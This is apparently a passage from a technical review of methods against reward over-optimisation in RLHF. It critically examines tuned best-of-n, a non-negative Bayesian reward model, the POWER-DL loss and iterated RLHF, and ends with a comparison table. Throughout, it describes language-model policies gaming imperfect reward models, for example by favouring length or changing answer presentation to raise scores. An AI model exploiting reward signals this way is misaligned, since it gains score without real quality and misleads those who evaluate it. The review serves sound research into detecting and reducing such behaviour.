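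Khalaf and colleagues report that HedgeTune found the peak for all three selection methods. To justify the search, they state a theorem that the golden reward, if it is bounded, has at most one turning point as optimisation increases. The theorem is too general as stated. Suppose half of the responses with ranks between 0.5 and 0.9 are correct, half of those above 0.99 are correct, and no others are. Best-of-n then has an accuracy of 32% at n = 3, 15% at n = 25 and 48% at n = 300, so it has two turning points. The conclusion holds if the average golden reward at each rank has at most one turning point as rank increases, which follows from Gui and colleagues' result in the previous section. Without that condition, a developer needs golden rewards across the whole range of n, because the golden reward may rise again after it first falls.

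A small golden sample can also give the wrong setting. Even the right setting helps only if the score on the true objective would otherwise fall, and in most of Gui and colleagues' tests on real reward models it fell little or not at all.

### Changing the reward model

The previous methods take the reward model's errors as given. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, try to make the reward model less likely to learn easy features such as length. An ordinary reward model can give its features positive or negative weights. Theirs describes each response by a list of factors that can't be negative, most of which should be zero or close to it. The score is

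r = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + … + θ_KΦ_K,

where θ_j is how strongly the response shows factor j, and Φ_j is a weight that is the same for all responses and also can't be negative.

Training fits a probability distribution to each θ and Φ instead of a single value. It maximises the likelihood of the human choices under the Bradley-Terry formula, minus a small penalty for moving these distributions away from ones concentrated near zero. A factor therefore keeps a large weight only if it helps predict people's choices. This is meant to remove the weight from factors that reflect chance patterns in the data. But if annotators consistently prefer long answers, a length factor predicts their choices, so this objective does not remove it.

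In tests, the new reward model relied less on length. On difficult pairs where the worse answer is longer and better formatted, its scores had a correlation of 0.12 with length, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary reward model. Duan and colleagues also report that under best-of-n, the gold score fell at high KL divergence with the ordinary reward model but not with the new one.

Their PPO results are mixed. They trained two 8-billion-parameter Llama policies on about 20,000 instructions and measured accuracy on eight benchmarks. The paper reports average gains of 12.15 and 6.57 points over the starting policies, but the baseline averages don't match the individual scores in the same table. Recalculated from those scores, the gains are 7.5 and 0.2 points. For the second policy, training with four of the five alternative reward models led to higher average accuracy than training with the new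 one.

For the first policy, two benchmarks account for 94% of the total improvement. Accuracy rose from 33% to 72% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and from 67% to 83% on a reading comprehension test. Training on 20,000 instructions is unlikely to have taught the model that many facts, so the trivia result probably reflects a change in how it presents its answers.

This is one of the few trials that also used human judges. Two experts compared 50 pairs of answers from the first optimised policy and the original Llama model. One preferred the optimised policy in 26 pairs and the original in 21, a difference well within chance. The other preferred the optimised policy 25 to 10. On a larger set, GPT-4.1 rated the optimised policy's answer better in 50% of pairs and the original's better in 22%, with the rest ties. These comparisons suggest that optimisation improved the answers, but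 they don't show that the new reward model preserved more of the gain, because they didn't compare its policy with one trained on an ordinary reward model.

### Changing the training loss

Methods such as DPO train the policy directly on comparisons, so any fix has to change the loss. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, start from two problems caused by chance in the data. Training may make a poor response too common because it was seldom compared and won by luck, or make a good response too rare because it lost by luck, even if the original policy gave it often. If two responses differ by 1 point of reward, the worse one wins a single comparison 27% of the time.

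They prove that a penalty for moving away from the reference policy doesn't prevent the first problem. In their example, there are three possible responses with rewards between 0 and 1, and the data cover the best one well. There can still be a probability of about 10% or more that a single lucky comparison leaves DPO and two related methods at least 0.15 below the best available policy. The chi-squared version of DPO described earlier can fail in the same way at some penalty strengths, because its guarantee assumes that the compared responses came from the reference policy, and developers often use comparisons of other models' responses.

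Their method, POWER-DL, has two parts. The first replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for weighted entropy,

−(the sum, over responses y, of w(y)·q(y)·ln q(y)),

where the weights w(y) can differ between responses. The bonus favours spreading probability over many responses, without pulling the policy towards its starting point. The training objective combines it with a cautious estimate of the reward, so that a response can't gain much from a few lucky comparisons. Rashidinejad and Tian prove that the resulting policy competes with the best policy that the data cover well.

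The second part, dynamic labels, addresses good responses that lost by chance. In ordinary training, each comparison changes the policy in proportion to the difference between its label and the predicted probability. If the label is 1 and the prediction is 0.3, the difference is 0.7, but if the label moves to 0.4 during training, the difference shrinks to 0.1. POWER-DL updates labels this way so that untrustworthy comparisons lose their influence and the policy stays closer to its starting point on those responses.

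In four combinations of datasets and starting models, POWER-DL scored higher than DPO on two instruction-following benchmarks judged by language models, by up to 13.0 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 11.5 on Arena-Hard. Accuracy on grade-school maths, which none of the methods directly optimised, is a useful check because it doesn't depend on a judge's preferences. In the worst of the four settings, it fell by 13.7 points with SimPO, a variant of DPO that has no reference policy, by 4.6 with DPO, and by 0.6 with POWER-DL. These results are for finished policies and don't show how quality changed with the amount of optimisation, so DPO might have done better if it had stopped earlier.

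### Collecting fresh labels

In iterated RLHF, developers collect comparisons of the current policy's responses, train a new reward model, optimise the policy against it, and repeat. This is meant to reduce the errors that arise because optimised responses differ from the original training data. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning curve to predict how much iteration should help.

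Their curve gives a golden gain of d·(α − β·log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy. Suppose a developer divides the distance d into k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. The prediction needs two assumptions: α and β are the same in every round, and distances add up across rounds. Each round then covers d/k and gains

(d/k)·(α − β·log(d/k)).

Multiplying by k and using log(d/k) = log d − log k gives a total of

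d·(α − β·log d + β·log k).

The benefit over a single round is therefore β·d·log k. It comes entirely from the β term, which Gao and colleagues attribute mostly to unfamiliar responses. The α term, which they link to the part of the gain lost to ordinary noise, stays the same, so fresh labels don't recover that part.

With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gain from a single round peaks at 1.36 standard deviations of the gold score, at d = 2.72. Four rounds over the same total distance would add 0.5 × 2.72 × log 4, or 1.88, for a total of 3.24. Under the formula, the developer could also go further, because k rounds can each repeat the first round's best result, which makes the peak k times as distant and k times as high. Four rounds would then gain 5.4 standard deviations.

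That can't continue for long, since there is a limit to how good answers can get. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to hold only up to some number of rounds. They also expect their curve to fail when a round covers too little distance, as it must, because it exceeds the square-root bound near the starting point. Assuming a constant β also means assuming that each new reward model is as good as the first, which probably requires collecting as many labels every time.

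Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, varied three choices in experiments with four rounds of RLHF. They used a 410-million-parameter policy, proxy reward models of 70 and 160 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 instructions and then ran 6,000 steps of PPO.

- The data for each new reward model could be the latest comparisons, all comparisons so far, or a sample from every round that kept the total constant.
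- The reward could come from the latest reward model, from the mean or minimum of all models so far, or from a single model with their averaged parameters.
- The policy could start each round from the original model, from the previous round's policy, or from a mixture of the two.

Over-optimisation generally shrank from round to round and gold scores rose, which is the direction predicted. But for most methods the improvements were small after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth with every design. Pooling all the comparisons worked much better than the other ways of handling the data.

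Starting again from the original model each round was the most reliable choice, although it discards the progress of earlier rounds. Policies that continued from a previous round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation, which a better reward model doesn't necessarily undo. This is a problem for the prediction, which assumes that each round builds on the last and gains as much as the first did.

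The experiment isn't an exact test of the formula, because the policy restarts from the original model and the distances from successive rounds can't be added together. It also doesn't separate the effect of fresh labels from the effect of more labels, since pooling gave the fourth reward model four times as much data as the first. Each round collected 1,000 comparisons, while Gao and colleagues' proxies needed roughly 2,000 to do much better than guessing, so the early improvement may come partly from having enough data. The control would be to collect all 4,000 comparisons from the original policy and train once. Bai and colleagues' comparison of two equally large datasets is better evidence that fresh labels matter.

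### Comparison of the methods

| Method | What it needs | Did it raise the peak or only delay the fall? | Who or what judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case or uncertainty-weighted ensemble (Coste and colleagues) | Four or five reward models | Prevented the fall in best-of-n, and probably raised the peak somewhat in PPO | Gold reward model |
| Ensemble with separate pretraining (Eisenstein and colleagues) | Several pretrained models | Did better than ensembles with shared pretraining, but shared errors remained; effect on the peak unclear | Other reward models and inspection of responses |
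| Penalty for unfamiliar responses (Yu and colleagues) | Prompts and ordinary responses, without labels | Raised the peak by 3.3 points on grade-school maths and reduced the fall | Answer key |
| Tuned best-of-n (Khalaf and colleagues) | Golden rewards for a sample of responses | Avoids the fall but can't raise the peak | The golden rewards used for tuning |
| Non-negative reward model (Duan and colleagues) | Ordinary comparisons and a modified reward model | Prevented the fall in best-of-n; effect on the peak in PPO unclear | Gold reward model, benchmarks, GPT-4.1 and two people |
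| POWER-DL (Rashidinejad and Tian) | Existing comparisons and a modified loss | Better final policies than DPO; effect on the peak unclear | Language model judges and an answer key |
| Iterated RLHF (Wolf and colleagues) | New labels in every round | Raised gold scores, with little improvement after round three, and reduced the fall | Gold reward model |
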